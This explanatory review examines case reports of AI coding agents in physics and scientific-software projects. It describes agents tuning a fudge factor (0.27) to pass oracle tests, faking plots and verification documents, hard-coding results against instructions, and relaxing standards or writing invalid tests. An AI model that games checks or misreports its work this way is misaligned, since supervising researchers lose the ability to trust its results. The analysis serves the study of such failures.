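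$$\Sigma^2(\mu) = \left[1 + f(2+f)\mu^2\right]\Sigma^2 + f^2\mu^2(\mu^2-1)\,\delta\Sigma^2.$$

Here $\mu$ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, so it is 1 along that line and 0 across it. The last term, with its own constant $\delta\Sigma^2$, is zero in both directions. If $f$ is 0.8, roughly its value six billion years ago, the exponent is 3.24 times as large along the line of sight as across it. At a scale where 90% of the ripple survives across the line of sight, 72% survives along it. At a smaller scale where 37% survives across the line of sight, 4% survives along it.

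### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong design

CLASS-PT has two ways of computing the multipoles, and the agent copied the wrong one. *Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS* (Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020) describes both. Without the damping, the spectrum depends on direction through a polynomial in $\mu$. A programmer can average the polynomial over all directions by hand and store the result as a fixed table of numbers for each multipole. This method is fast, but CLASS-PT uses it only if the user turns the damping off. With the damping on, CLASS-PT computes the spectrum as a function of both $k$ and $\mu$, applies the damping at each angle, and then averages numerically over 40 angles.

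The exponential rules out the fast route. It contains every even power of $\mu$, and the weight of each power changes with $k$, so no fixed table can hold the answer. *Anisotropic three-point statistics of the peculiar velocity and galaxy density fields* (2026) deals with a related difficulty in a statistic for triplets of points. Without damping, that statistic's expansion in angles stops at a finite order. Damping introduces all the higher orders, so anyone who truncates the expansion has to check that the leftover terms are small.

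The agent's code had fixed tables, and the reference results it had to match included the damping. The agent spent 33 of the 57 sessions adjusting coefficients, with errors between 8% and 86%. Some of the larger percentages may come from dividing by small reference values. In the simplest approximation, with $f$ at 0.8, the hexadecapole for matter is less than a tenth of the monopole, so the same absolute error is a much larger percentage of the hexadecapole. Even an 8% error was far outside a 1% tolerance.

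The project's shared changelog did not help much here, though it did stop the agent from repeating finished work. On the third day, for example, the agent found that it had spaced a grid of wavenumbers logarithmically where the method needed even spacing, and no later session went back to that problem. During the long stall, each session also recorded its attempts faithfully and tried something new, so the log showed a methodical search. No single entry gave reason to suspect that the whole search was in the wrong place.

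Nguyen eventually asked the agent to reconsider its route through CLASS-PT, but the agent kept it. Then Nguyen named the missing physics, the direction-dependent damping of the ripple, and the agent redesigned the code to compute the full dependence on $k$ and $\mu$. According to Nguyen, the agent had already surveyed the CLASS-PT source code, so it had enough information.

Why the hint worked is less clear, and the evidence so far is one stuck agent and one successful hint. Naming the effect gave the agent a physical idea, but also something to look for in the reference code, where only one of the two routes contains a direction-dependent damping factor. A pointer to the right function, with no physics in it, might have worked as well. Nguyen acknowledges this and proposes an experiment that would give stuck agents a general prompt, a physics concept or a code pointer, one at a time.

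Nguyen also suggests calling in a person after roughly five to ten sessions without steady improvement. Nguyen estimates that this would have ended the stall around session 30 instead of session 56.

### The search for α

According to the development log, the redesign was made on 8 April and the patch the next day. The code now looped over angles, but the damping in one part of the calculation still did not depend on angle.

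That part was the tree-level term. Calculations of this kind start from a first approximation, called tree level, and add a correction called one-loop. In real space the tree-level formula in CLASS-PT is

$$P_{\text{tree}}(k) = P_{\text{nw}}(k) + e^{-k^2\Sigma^2}\left(1 + k^2\Sigma^2\right)P_{\text{w}}(k).$$

The one-loop correction already contains the first-order effect of the large-scale flows, so Chudaykin and colleagues include the extra $k^2\Sigma^2$ in the bracket to avoid counting that effect twice. For small $k^2\Sigma^2$, the exponential times the bracket is $1 - (k^2\Sigma^2)^2/2$ plus smaller terms, so the first-order damping cancels. It cancels only if the coefficient of $k^2\Sigma^2$ in the bracket is exactly 1.

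The agent replaced that coefficient with an adjustable number:

$$P_{\text{tree}}(k) = P_{\text{nw}}(k) + e^{-k^2\Sigma^2}\left(1 + \alpha\, k^2\Sigma^2\right)P_{\text{w}}(k).$$

It searched for a value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and at 0.27 the errors of all nine spectra fell below 1% across hundreds of wavenumbers. This value means that the program counts 73% of the first-order damping twice. The extra damping is spurious, but the code had too little damping in redshift space because it left out the additional blurring along the line of sight.

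The formulas show how one number could stand in for an effect that varies with direction, and why it could do so only locally. The table gives the value of $\alpha$ at which the formula that ignores direction matches the correct one for the tree-level ripple in the matter monopole, with the $\delta\Sigma^2$ term left out. A growth rate of 0.5 is roughly today's value.

| $k^2\Sigma^2$ | α needed when $f$ = 0 (real space) | α needed when $f$ = 0.5 | α needed when $f$ = 0.8 |
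|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

The required number falls as the scale gets smaller and as the growth rate rises. A search for one value that does tolerably well at every scale in nine spectra will end up between the values that different scales require, though this rough calculation for one spectrum doesn't reproduce 0.27 exactly. The growth rate depends on the epoch and on the amount of matter in the universe, so the patched code would need a different value for another epoch or cosmology, much as the pendulum factor of 1.073 was right at only one amplitude.

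The patch could pass in real space, where the correct value is 1, because the tolerance was wide compared with the ripple. Suppose the ripple is 3% of the smooth curve at the scale where the bracket matters most. Dropping the $k^2\Sigma^2$ term entirely would then change the spectrum by 1.1%, which fails the test. Keeping 27% of the term would give an error of 0.8%, which passes. But 0.8% is more than a quarter of the ripple, which cosmologists want to measure with surveys.

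### The rule against fudge factors

Nguyen's instructions to the agent included a written rule against fudge factors, and the agent followed it literally. It put the number in a term that belongs in the damping formula, where it looked like an ordinary coefficient, rather than rescaling the final output to match the reference. Someone applying a rule like this has to decide which numbers count as fudge factors, and the agent seems to have accepted this one once the errors fell.

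The reference calculation already has many free parameters, so one more may have looked unremarkable. One of the existing parameters describes how strongly galaxies trace the matter around them. Others, called counterterms, are the adjustable coefficients of an effective field theory. Chudaykin and colleagues explain that symmetry determines the form of each counterterm, while its size has to come from data. But the coefficient that the agent turned into $\alpha$ is not a free parameter, because theory fixes its value.

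Direction-blind damping can also be a legitimate shortcut. Chudaykin and colleagues tried it in the one-loop correction and found that it left noticeable oscillating errors, mostly from one type of integral. The exact direction-dependent damping took little computation for that type, so they used it instead. For the other, slower type, the shortcut changed the full spectra by no more than about 0.1%, and they adopted it for part of the galaxy calculation. They knew roughly how much error it introduced because they had compared it with the full formula, whereas the agent had compared $\alpha$ only with the results it was trying to match.

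According to the same paper, when someone uses the code to fit survey data, smooth counterterms can absorb a smooth error without biasing the cosmological results. The error from $\alpha$ oscillates because it is proportional to the ripple, so these counterterms could not absorb it, and the fit might shift the cosmological parameters instead.

The correct fix took three lines and removed $\alpha$. The agent went back to the CLASS-PT source and put the direction-dependent damping inside the loop over angles that it had already written:

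$$P_{\text{tree}}(k,\mu) = (b_1 + f\mu^2)^2\left[P_{\text{nw}}(k) + e^{-k^2\Sigma^2(\mu)}\left(1 + k^2\Sigma^2(\mu)\right)P_{\text{w}}(k)\right],$$

where $b_1$ is the number for how strongly galaxies trace matter. The bracket has its coefficient of 1 back. Kobayashi and Akitsu (2026), in *Fast and accurate differentiable code of the galaxy power spectrum*, use the same expression in their own JAX program, also with nothing tuned in the damping. *Euclid preparation* (2026), from work on the Euclid space telescope, likewise has damping that is equal in all directions in real space and depends on angle in redshift space. The patch had lasted 50 minutes.

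### How the patch came to light

Nguyen gives more than one account of how this happened. The abstract lists testing at diverse parameter points among the practices critical for catching what the oracle tests missed, but the body of the paper says such tests had been running since the project began and did not catch $\alpha$.

Nguyen says that the patched code passed every oracle test because the agent had tuned it at the same fiducial point used for testing, and that it gave wrong values at any other cosmology. If the tests at other cosmologies ran on the patched code, they should have failed, unless the errors there stayed within the tolerance. They may not have run in the 50 minutes before the fix, or they may have covered other outputs. The formula gives good reason to expect that 0.27 would be wrong elsewhere, as the table above shows, but much less reason to expect that the error would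 always exceed 1%, because the ripple is so small. Testing at several parameter points is sensible, but this episode is weak evidence for it.

There are also two descriptions of how the made-up factor was caught. In one, setting $\alpha$ to zero pushed the real-space errors above 1%, which showed that the number was compensating for a structural defect. In the other, the physicist asked whether 0.27 appears anywhere in CLASS-PT. The agent correctly answered that it does not, but had never raised the question itself. Both may have happened within the 50 minutes, but they are different kinds of check, and a reader who wants to copy the method needs to know which one revealed the problem.

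Setting $\alpha$ to zero is not decisive on its own, because setting $b_1$ to zero would also ruin the galaxy spectra, and $b_1$ is a legitimate parameter. Interpreting the result requires knowing what the coefficient should be. Setting the growth rate $f$ to zero would be a cleaner limiting-case check. With no velocities to distort the distances, redshift space becomes real space and theory requires a coefficient of exactly 1, so any other value is wrong even if it scores well.

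The question about CLASS-PT addresses the number's origin more directly. It suits a project meant only to reproduce CLASS-PT, where any coefficient missing from the reference needs an explanation. It would be less useful in original research, where a correct new term would also be missing from the reference.

A tighter tolerance might have caught the patch even at the fiducial point. Chudaykin and colleagues give a baseline accuracy of 0.1% for CLASS-PT, ten times stricter than the 1% that the patched code met. But the corrected CLAX-PT might have failed it too. In Nguyen's final table, one of the nine spectra still has a maximum error of 1.43%. That table measures error differently from the earlier tests, so we can't use it to tell whether the correct formula scored better or worse than the patch, and the case for the correct formula comes from its derivation.

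### Fifteen supervision events

Nguyen counts 15 supervision events. According to the abstract, the agent resolved ten on its own by running tests and revising, the physicist's knowledge sped up two more, and the agent could not resolve the other three. Most of the events were ordinary slips, including seven mistakes in copying an algorithm and three in units or conventions, such as a stray factor of $h^3$, where $h$ is the scaled expansion rate of the universe.

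The row-by-row table in the appendix doesn't quite match this summary. It marks 11 events as autonomous, including the introduction of $\alpha$ and a change to a test, which was needed because the hexadecapole crosses zero and a percentage error means little there. The abstract's total of ten works if the three failures are the introduction of $\alpha$, its removal and the redesign. The appendix also reaches ten, but it does so by listing the test change separately, so it counts the introduction of $\alpha$ as an autonomous success.

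Nguyen says the count of problems is a matter of judgement and gives a range of 13 to 15. The count is 13 if the introduction and removal of $\alpha$ are merged into one event and the change to the test is dropped. Of those 13, the agent solved nine alone and two with help, and it did not solve the long stall or the patch.

The abstract also says that all three failures evaded detection by the oracle tests. That is true of the patch, but it can't be true of the stall in any ordinary sense, because oracle tests detect errors of 8% to 86%. During those 33 sessions, the tests correctly showed that the code was wrong but not that the design was to blame. The two failures therefore need different remedies. Better tests could expose a patch like $\alpha$, but they would only have shown the stuck agent again that its code was wrong.

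The classification rests mainly on Nguyen's memory, because the log records each technical fix but not whether the physicist or the agent proposed it. A second pass rebuilt the table from the same log without access to the original. The two versions agreed on the type of problem in all 15 rows and on the level of human help in 12. Nguyen says the agent was the reviewer and no independent person took part. The two rows about $\alpha$ are rated high confidence, and the other 13 are rated medium.

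Nobody can settle these questions from the original conversations, because the session transcripts had been deleted by the time Nguyen audited the project. Nguyen gives this as the reason for not reporting what the work cost to run. Readers also cannot see how Nguyen worded the unsuccessful prompt asking the agent to reconsider, or whether the agent expressed any doubt about 0.27. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) recommends publishing full transcripts, partly so that later researchers can look for misconceptions in the prompts. The code, development log and commit history of CLAX-PT are public.

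Nguyen saw no case in which the physicist's intuition was wrong or slower than the agent's own path. That record also reflects a selection effect, because Nguyen stepped in only after several sessions without progress and so had few chances to lead the agent astray. Nguyen notes that a fair comparison would have an independent judge assess the decisions of both the physicist and the agent.

### Explanatory agency

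Nguyen argues that the agent lacked "explanatory agency", which means asking unprompted whether the current approach is the right one and being able to defend the answer. In Nguyen's view, the agent judges whether the output matches the target, while the physicist judges whether the mechanism behind it makes physical sense. Nguyen argues that a graduate student who found that 0.27 worked would grow uncomfortable with it and eventually ask where it came from.

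The long stall supports this description fairly well, because the agent kept its design through 33 sessions and a direct request to reconsider. The patch is weaker evidence. Nguyen's imaginary student gets to the question "eventually", while the agent had 50 minutes before the physicist stepped in. Given how agents use test results, it quite likely would never have returned to a passing test, but the project was too short to tell.

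Nguyen also concludes that the design of the supervision, not the model's capability, determined whether the output could be trusted. The paper's details point to a narrower conclusion, that Nguyen's knowledge of how the ripple should behave resolved both failures. The abstract credits shared changelogs, along with tests at several parameter points, with bringing the stalled work to light, but the body says the changelogs could not reveal that the whole design was at fault. The rule against fudge factors did not stop the agent from committing one, and it took effect only when a physicist applied it to a particular number. A supervisor with the same procedures but less knowledge of physics, such as Mishra-Sharma in the CLAX project, might have accepted $\alpha$.

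Nguyen did not vary the model's capability. The project had one kind of agent, one supervisor and one area of physics, so it cannot show what a stronger model would have done under the same supervision. Nguyen says scaling alone would not obviously supply the missing ability, but leaves open whether a more capable agent would ask about the factor unprompted.

Nguyen contrasts CLAX-PT with an earlier Anthropic project whose methods it adapted, in which agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run) over roughly 2,000 sessions. Nguyen argues that tests were enough for the compiler because it has no physical mechanism to get wrong. This overstates the difference, since a compiler also has to handle untested programs, and an agent could write special cases for the tested ones. The compiler's advantage is that developers can try it on a huge supply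 of existing programs, which makes a narrow patch much harder to hide. CLAX-PT could also have been tested at more points, since CLASS-PT computes a full set of spectra for a new cosmology in about a second.

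## Other case reports from AI-assisted research

Nguyen's account of CLAX-PT describes one project and one calibrated patch. Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation and in March 2026 published an account with many more such episodes. Other researchers have reported cases from nuclear physics, statistics and genomics.

### A particle-physics paper in 110 drafts

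When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles. The C-parameter describes the spray's shape, from 0 for two narrow jets flying apart to 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions. With only three particles, it cannot exceed 0.75, so the simplest prediction ends abruptly there. Near that edge, which physicists call the Sudakov shoulder, the usual term-by-term calculation breaks down because every term contains large logarithms. Resummation fixes this by adding up the largest parts of all the terms at once. Schwartz's target was a correct resummed prediction near the shoulder, with a derivation and an uncertainty estimate.

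Schwartz chose a problem that an expert could solve without AI and communicated with the agent only through text prompts. The work took the last two weeks of December 2025 and went through 110 drafts. After three days the agent had a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references, and it looked professional until Schwartz read it closely.

The agent had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of finding the errors that made them disagree. Matching plots were a proxy for a prediction that follows from the theory. Schwartz uncovered the adjustments by questioning the details. One formula contained a term with ln(3) that seemed off, and when Schwartz pressed the agent about it, the agent replied that it had been masking the problem. Schwartz does not say what the problem was. A term like this is harder to spot than Nguyen's 0.27, because correct integrals often produce logarithms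 of small whole numbers.

Later Schwartz asked for a plot of the prediction with an uncertainty band. The calculation has hard, jet and soft parts, which cover the initial collision, the narrow jets and the low-energy radiation, and each part requires a choice of energy scale. An exact answer would not depend on these choices, so physicists vary the scales and use the resulting spread to estimate what the approximation leaves out. The agent decided that the variations in the hard part were too large and dropped them. It then decided that the curve was not smooth enough and adjusted it.

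Dropping one part can shrink an uncertainty band a great deal. If the three parts contributed independent uncertainties of 8%, 4% and 3%, the total would be √(64 + 16 + 9), or 9.4%. Without the first, it would be 5%. The agent had produced a plot that looked like a good result, when the target was an honest estimate of the error. Schwartz writes that the plots were too good, but does not say exactly what revealed the problem. By then, asking the agent to double-check had stopped turning up mistakes. The corrected plot in the final paper looks similar to the faked one, so a reader could not have told from appearance which was right.

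The agent's checks had the same weakness. A resummed formula must agree with the ordinary calculation when expanded term by term. Schwartz asked the agent to verify this, and it repeatedly wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. In one document, the agent described the coefficients as constructed to satisfy a consistency condition, so the condition was certain to hold. The agent was reporting agreement without testing whether the paper's own formulas agreed. When Schwartz objected, it conceded that it had invented terms in the document and verified nothing.

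Another formula passed for a trivial reason. The agent had simplified the resummed prediction to

$$\text{NLL} = \text{Singular} \times \text{Sudakov},$$

where "Singular" is the part of the ordinary calculation that causes trouble near the shoulder, and the Sudakov factor should contain the resummed logarithms. With the Sudakov factor set to 1, the two sides agree automatically. This agreement was the proxy, and the target was the correct Sudakov factor, which the comparison did not test at all. The pendulum formula $T_0(1 + a\,\theta_0^2)$ likewise gives the right period for tiny swings whatever the value of $a$. A limiting-case check can rule out a formula, but it cannot support the part that the limit switches off. The agent admitted the problem only after hours of debugging.

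### A wrong formula that looked natural

The most serious error in the draft was in its factorisation formula, which describes how the hard, jet and soft parts combine and on which the whole paper depended. The agent had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Unlike a patch, this error involved no tuning of numbers, and the formula looked natural enough that Schwartz, who has written a textbook on quantum field theory, also missed the error at first. An expert's impression that a formula looks right is therefore also a proxy for correctness. Nguyen saw no case in which the physicist's intuition was wrong, but Schwartz's experience shows that such intuition can fail.

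Schwartz needed hours to confirm that the jet part was at fault. After a two-sentence prompt, the agent derived a new jet function and corrected the formula. The agent did not know which further checks to run, so Schwartz took it through the standard ones, such as testing whether the arbitrary energy scales cancel between the parts, as they must. Each check exposed bugs, and the agent could run each one in about five minutes once Schwartz had named it.

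Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. The models caught some of each other's errors, and agreement among all three was a good sign. But Schwartz found a few places where all three had missed terms, and none of them could resolve a stray log(4π). Models that learned from much the same textbooks may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent derivations.

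Schwartz writes that the agent "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice". The account gives good evidence that the agent faked results, but not that it hoped to go unnoticed. Several of its admissions came after Schwartz had challenged it, and Schwartz also found that under pressure it tended to give whatever answer seemed wanted, so it might confess to a motive it did not have. The evidence of faking is stronger because it comes from the work itself, which left out the hard variations and included invented coefficients.

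The corrected paper came out on 5 January 2026, and Schwartz stands by it. It contains a new factorisation theorem and predictions that experimenters can test, and Schwartz says other physicists are already using it. Schwartz considers it a valuable contribution to quantum field theory and perhaps Schwartz's most important paper, though for its method rather than its physics. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a graduate student. Using AI saved a lot of time even after a week spent correcting results, but this depended on a supervisor who could have done the calculation alone.

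### A textbook shortcut in nuclear physics

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng et al., 2026) asked agents to reproduce the results of published physics papers by writing the programs from scratch. One task required a Skyrme–Hartree–Fock calculation of nuclear structure. In this method, each proton or neutron moves in an average field that all the others create. The field and the particles' motion depend on each other, so the program recalculates both until they agree. The agent instead solved the Schrödinger equation for a single particle in a fixed field, a common textbook simplification.

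Its binding energies and nuclear radii were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particle levels were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV (million electronvolts), when the tolerance was 0.5 MeV. Even a crude model can get a nucleus's radius about right, because the radius grows roughly as the cube root of the number of particles, but the level energies depend sensitively on the field that the agent had held fixed.

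If Qiu and colleagues had checked only binding energies and radii, the shortcut would have looked successful. They could see the error because experts had already done the full calculation and they compared level energies too. A scientist using an agent for a new calculation would have no existing result to check against. The agent's explanation would not have helped much either, since in similar cases agents tended to identify the right method in their write-ups and then implement a different one.

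In another task, an agent had to simulate a chain of interacting quantum particles. It wrote what looked like a complete simulation, but one stage only repeated the warm-up. Instead of using the simulation's output, its plotting scripts drew exponential decay curves from constants written into the code, although the instructions had forbidden hard-coded results. The output files had the required format, but several key results were wrong by orders of magnitude. This is fabrication, a more serious failure than replacing one model with a simpler one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift away from their instructions during long tasks. That explanation fits this case, but so does the simpler one that the agent could not get the simulation to work and needed something to submit.

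### A statistics package that agreed on average

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, July 2026) presents eight accounts of agents working on scientific software, mostly in biology. In one, Bai and Ho used GPT-5.2 to rewrite bayesm, a statistics package that economists use to model consumers' choices. The basic rewrite matched the original within a tolerance they had fixed in advance. They then had the agent add two extensions, and both contained errors that some of the tests missed.

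The first extension was a new sampler, the part of a Bayesian program that draws thousands of plausible values for each parameter to represent uncertainty about it. The sampler should take large steps for parameters with a wide range of plausible values and small steps for those with a narrow range, so it needs an estimate of each parameter's variance. The agent's code supplied one divided by the variance instead.

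The sampler still passed its first comparison, in which all the parameters had roughly the same spread. If every variance is 4, the code returns 1/4 for each, and the sampler can compensate by automatically adjusting its one overall step size. If the variances are 1 and 4, the code returns 1 and 1/4, and no overall step size can fix the mismatch. Bai and Ho saw the failure on another model, where one parameter had about nine times the spread of the others and the sampler barely moved along it. The automatic adjustment acted as a calibrated patch, although it was a normal part of the method and nobody intended it to hide an error.

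The other extension let consumers' preferences depend on their characteristics in more flexible ways. To avoid fitting noise, the original program shrinks its estimates towards zero by an amount that it adapts to each coefficient. The agent replaced this rule with a single fixed number. In a test with 946 people and 14 coefficients, the new program's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but for 11 of the 14 coefficients, the average differed by more than the tolerance. This is possible because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so adding 5 to every prediction would not change it.

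Bai and Ho reran the program with tighter and looser shrinkage. For the coefficient of most interest, the share of variation the model explained was 0.063 with tighter shrinkage, 0.152 with the agent's number and 0.272 with looser shrinkage. The original program gave 0.214. A search between the agent's number and the looser one could probably have matched 0.214, but this calibrated patch would still have been wrong for other coefficients, because no single number suits them all. Bai and Ho instead restored the original rule.

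The sampler had another defect, which biased a parameter that the comparisons of averages did not cover. Bai and Ho exposed it by repeatedly simulating data from known parameter values and checking where the true values ranked among the sampler's draws. With a correct sampler, the true values are equally likely to fall at any rank, but here the ranks were clearly skewed toward one end.

### When the test is wrong

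Agents often write the tests as well as the code, which makes passing those tests even weaker evidence that the code is correct. Ferguson, another contributor to Li and colleagues' report, used an agent to build a library that compresses DNA-sequencing signals. The agent kept trying simplified but incorrect methods, and it wrote plausible-looking tests that passed but were invalid. Ferguson caught these attempts by reading the code at every iteration.

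Ewels had a different problem while using an agent to combine 15 quality-control tools for sequencing data into one program. The agent nearly always noticed when its output differed slightly from that of the original tools, but instead of tuning the code to match, it tended to relax the standard and call the differences "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" so that it could finish. Ewels relied on automatic comparisons with the original tools and never let the agent judge its own output.

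A faulty test can also lead an agent to change code that was not at fault. Ahangari, Goyal and Masoudi built a program that inserts known mutations into real sequencing data. One of their checks showed an imbalance between the two DNA strands that came from how the check sampled the data, but the agents responded by changing the program. An agent that treats every failed test as a fault in the code will make this mistake whenever the test is wrong, so somebody has to check the tests too.

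### An agent that warned about the best score

Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, report a case in which the agent itself pointed out the gap between the metric and the target quantity. They had the agent search for pulse sequences that protect the quantum states used in sensors. A simulation of three interacting spins gave each sequence a score, and each extra point meant an error 2.72 times smaller. The best sequence scored 19.49 and another scored 16.17, so by this measure the best sequence's error was about 28 times smaller.

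The agent also had to test promising sequences under 23 other sets of conditions, and it warned that the top scorer beat the lower-scoring sequence in only two of them. A separate simulation gave each spin its own random frequency shift, which the original score had left out. With fairly mild shifts, the top scorer did worse than a published sequence, while the lower-scoring sequence beat the published one at every level of disorder. These tests are closer to the target than the score was, but they are still proxies, because nobody reports having tried either sequence on real hardware.

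In another of Reed and colleagues' projects, an agent looked for a model of the light that a defect in a crystal emits. It rejected six models that had each set a new record for goodness of fit, five of them because they were worse at predicting measurements withheld from the fit. The agents reported that the chosen model includes two features with no counterpart in existing theory. These features could represent real effects or just make up for flaws in the model, and Reed and colleagues propose further measurements to distinguish the competing models.

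These agents worked under instructions designed to prevent metric gaming, and they could not change the scoring code. The cases show that an agent can report that a score is misleading when its task includes tests that reveal the problem, but not that it would have thought of those tests unprompted. Nguyen found that ability missing.

### What case reports can and cannot show

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that an AI system can satisfy a proxy and miss the target. Case reports also show how this happens, which can help people design tests. They can include details that a pass rate would not reveal, such as an automatic step size hiding an inverted variance or a check passing because one factor was 1.

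Case reports cannot show how often this problem happens, mainly because people can only report the patches they catch. If supervisors report patches in ten of 100 projects, those may be the only ten with patches, or another 40 may have undetected patches and be counted as successes. Published cases probably also overrepresent patches that look odd, such as the number 0.27 or a curve that is too smooth. Schwartz's factorisation formula looked natural, and a less persistent supervisor might have published it.

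The choice of projects adds further bias. Li and colleagues state that their eight accounts are retrospective and not a representative sample. Anthropic published Schwartz's account, and OpenAI employees coordinated Li and colleagues' report, so both companies had a reason to favour projects that ended well. But dramatic failures also make good stories, so the published cases could make the problem look more or less common than it is. The cases also involve models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, that now have more capable successors.

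These reports also don't compare agents with people. Schwartz says a graduate student's first project would have needed just as much checking, although a student would not have handed over a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. Supervisors in several fields independently found that an agent's claim that its work is correct is poor evidence. This finding is more secure than any single case, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. To measure one, researchers have to choose the tasks before they know the outcomes and then examine every run, as *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) does with 100 research tasks.

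## An experiment on right results with wrong explanations

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) looks for runs in which an agent's result holds up but its own data contradict its explanation. Eulig, a physicist at Harvard, gave every agent the same task and then examined every run. The agents had to use the light that reaches a single sensor to tell two kinds of particle apart. The target quantity was a measure that works for a known physical reason, so that scientists can predict where else it will work. The proxy was how well the measure separated the particles in the agent's simulations.

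### Telling muons from electrons by their light

IceCube is a neutrino observatory made of light sensors buried in a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. A neutrino that hits the ice can produce an electron or a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Both travel faster than light does in ice, so they give off Cherenkov light, the optical counterpart of a sonic boom, in a cone at about 42° to their path. Knowing which particle made the light helps physicists identify the type of neutrino.

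At the energy in this experiment, 40 GeV (billion electronvolts), a muon travels 100 to 200 metres and emits light along its whole path. An electron sets off a shower of secondary particles within a few metres, and their combined light spreads in nearly all directions. *IceCube event reconstruction* (Yuan, 2024) describes the muon's first photons as lying on the Cherenkov cone and the shower's light as diffuse, with a spherical front. A sensor near a muon's path therefore records a sharp first burst, followed by later photons that scattered in the ice or came from secondary particles. Light from a shower arrives more gradually.

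The early fraction measures how sharp the first burst is. For each event, meaning one particle passing the sensor, it is the share of photons that arrive within $W$ nanoseconds of the first one:

$$f_{\text{early}}(W) = \frac{\text{number of photons with } t - t_{\text{first}} \le W}{\text{number of photons}}.$$

The measure came from the experimenter's earlier work. Eulig (2025) simulated it in *WaνePID* with a 3-nanosecond window and found a higher early fraction for muons at every distance. The size of the gap depended on distance and energy, so the paper's IceCube method combines early light with distance instead of using a fixed cutoff.

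### Four prompts and 28 runs

Each agent could run six simulations in Geant4, a program that models particles passing through matter. Each simulation sent 50 muons or 50 electrons past the sensor at a distance between 10 and 25 metres. The agent then analysed the data and wrote a report with no human help. Every prompt included a warning that a real detector typically reconstructs only about ten light pulses per event, so the method had to work with that few.

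Eulig wrote four prompts. In the open prompt, Eulig asked whether arrival times can distinguish the particles and left the method to the agent. The five-step prompt contained the same question but required the agent to plan its plots, make them, revise them, write a section on what could be wrong, and only then conclude. The formula prompt supplied the early fraction and the physics behind it. The misleading prompt included background with a false claim and a request for the single best measure with a physical explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 ran five times with each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran once each.

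Eulig coded a run as "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" when the separation the agent demonstrated held up on recalculation but the agent's explanation failed. An explanation could fail because the agent's data contradicted its physics, or because the agent stated a general rule that the data contradicted at another distance. The table shows how many runs met this definition.

| Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 |
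|---|---|---|
| Open | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five-step | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Formula | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The failure rate depends on which runs are counted as having had a chance to fail. Of the 20 Opus runs, six offered no mechanism, so they could not have a wrong one, and another five received the mechanism in the prompt. The remaining nine gave their own explanation, and four of them failed.

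Eulig coded all the runs alone, after they had finished, and judged only the reasoning in the final reports. The simulation data are public, so others can check the numbers, but coding borderline cases takes judgement. On the open prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to separate muon and electron events almost completely at 10 metres. On recalculation, its measure ranked a random muon event and a random electron event in the right order only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Eulig coded this as an ordinary failure because the result was wrong. The full paper counts three "wrong mechanism" failures for Gemini, while the abstract on the conference website counts four, probably because of this run.

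### A time window that tracked the number of photons

Three of the five Opus agents with the open prompt made the same mistake. They used a window covering the first 20–25% of each event's duration, measured from its first photon to its last, instead of a window of fixed length. At 10 metres this window held an average of 92% of the photons in electron events and 69% in muon events. The agents concluded that a compact shower produces a sharper front of light. One wrote that "electrons concentrate more photons in the leading edge".

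The difference actually came from the number of photons. At 10 metres the median electron event had 114 photons and the median muon event had 14. An event's duration depends on its last photon, and an event with more photons is more likely to include a very late one.

This effect can separate the particles even if their light has identical timing. Suppose that for both particles, 98% of photons arrive within 20 nanoseconds of the first and the other 2% arrive about 100 nanoseconds after it. An event with 114 photons has a 90% chance of including a late one, compared with 25% for an event with 14. With a late photon, the first quarter of the event lasts about 25 nanoseconds and holds nearly all the light. Without one, it lasts at most 5 nanoseconds and can miss much of the light.

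At 25 metres both particles produced about four photons per event, and the fraction inside the window was 0.51 for both. A fixed window of 1 nanosecond reverses the order at close range. On the same events at 10 metres, the early fraction is 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, so the muons have the sharper front. All three agents had the data for this calculation, but none did it.

The agents noticed that the separation faded with distance and limited their claims accordingly. Their explanation was wrong, though, and could mislead someone who relied on it. Lower-energy electrons produce fewer photons, so they would probably look more like muons by this measure, and the agents did not warn of that. Nobody tuned the window to pass a test, so it is not a calibrated patch. But it has the same main weakness, because its good score came from something other than the physics that was supposed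 to produce it.

### How the prompts changed the results

None of the five Opus agents with the open prompt chose the fixed-window early fraction as its main measure. All five with the formula prompt calculated it correctly and warned that it becomes unreliable at 25 metres. If the prompts made no difference, a split this complete would happen by chance about once in 126 experiments. But the formula prompt told the agents to calculate this measure, so their success shows that they could carry out and test a method somebody else had specified, not that they could have found it themselves.

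Choosing a different measure isn't an error in itself. One agent with the open prompt used the lopsidedness of the arrival times, stated the limits of its claim, and was not among the failures. The early fraction also has limits. At 25 metres, where few photons arrive, it put muons and electrons in the wrong order in 11 of 26 runs. The overall spread of arrival times, which Eulig considers less sound, did so in only 5.

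The five-step prompt asked the agent to name, for each conclusion, one way it could be an artefact and one way it could fail at another distance or energy. No Opus run with this prompt met the definition of failure, but four of the five agents dropped timing. Three of these chose the number of photons and one chose a statistical combination of features, and none offered a mechanism. The prompt seems to have prevented wrong explanations mostly by leading the agents to stop explaining. Photon count works well when every particle has the same energy, as here, but in a real detector a faint event could also be a low-energy or distant electron.

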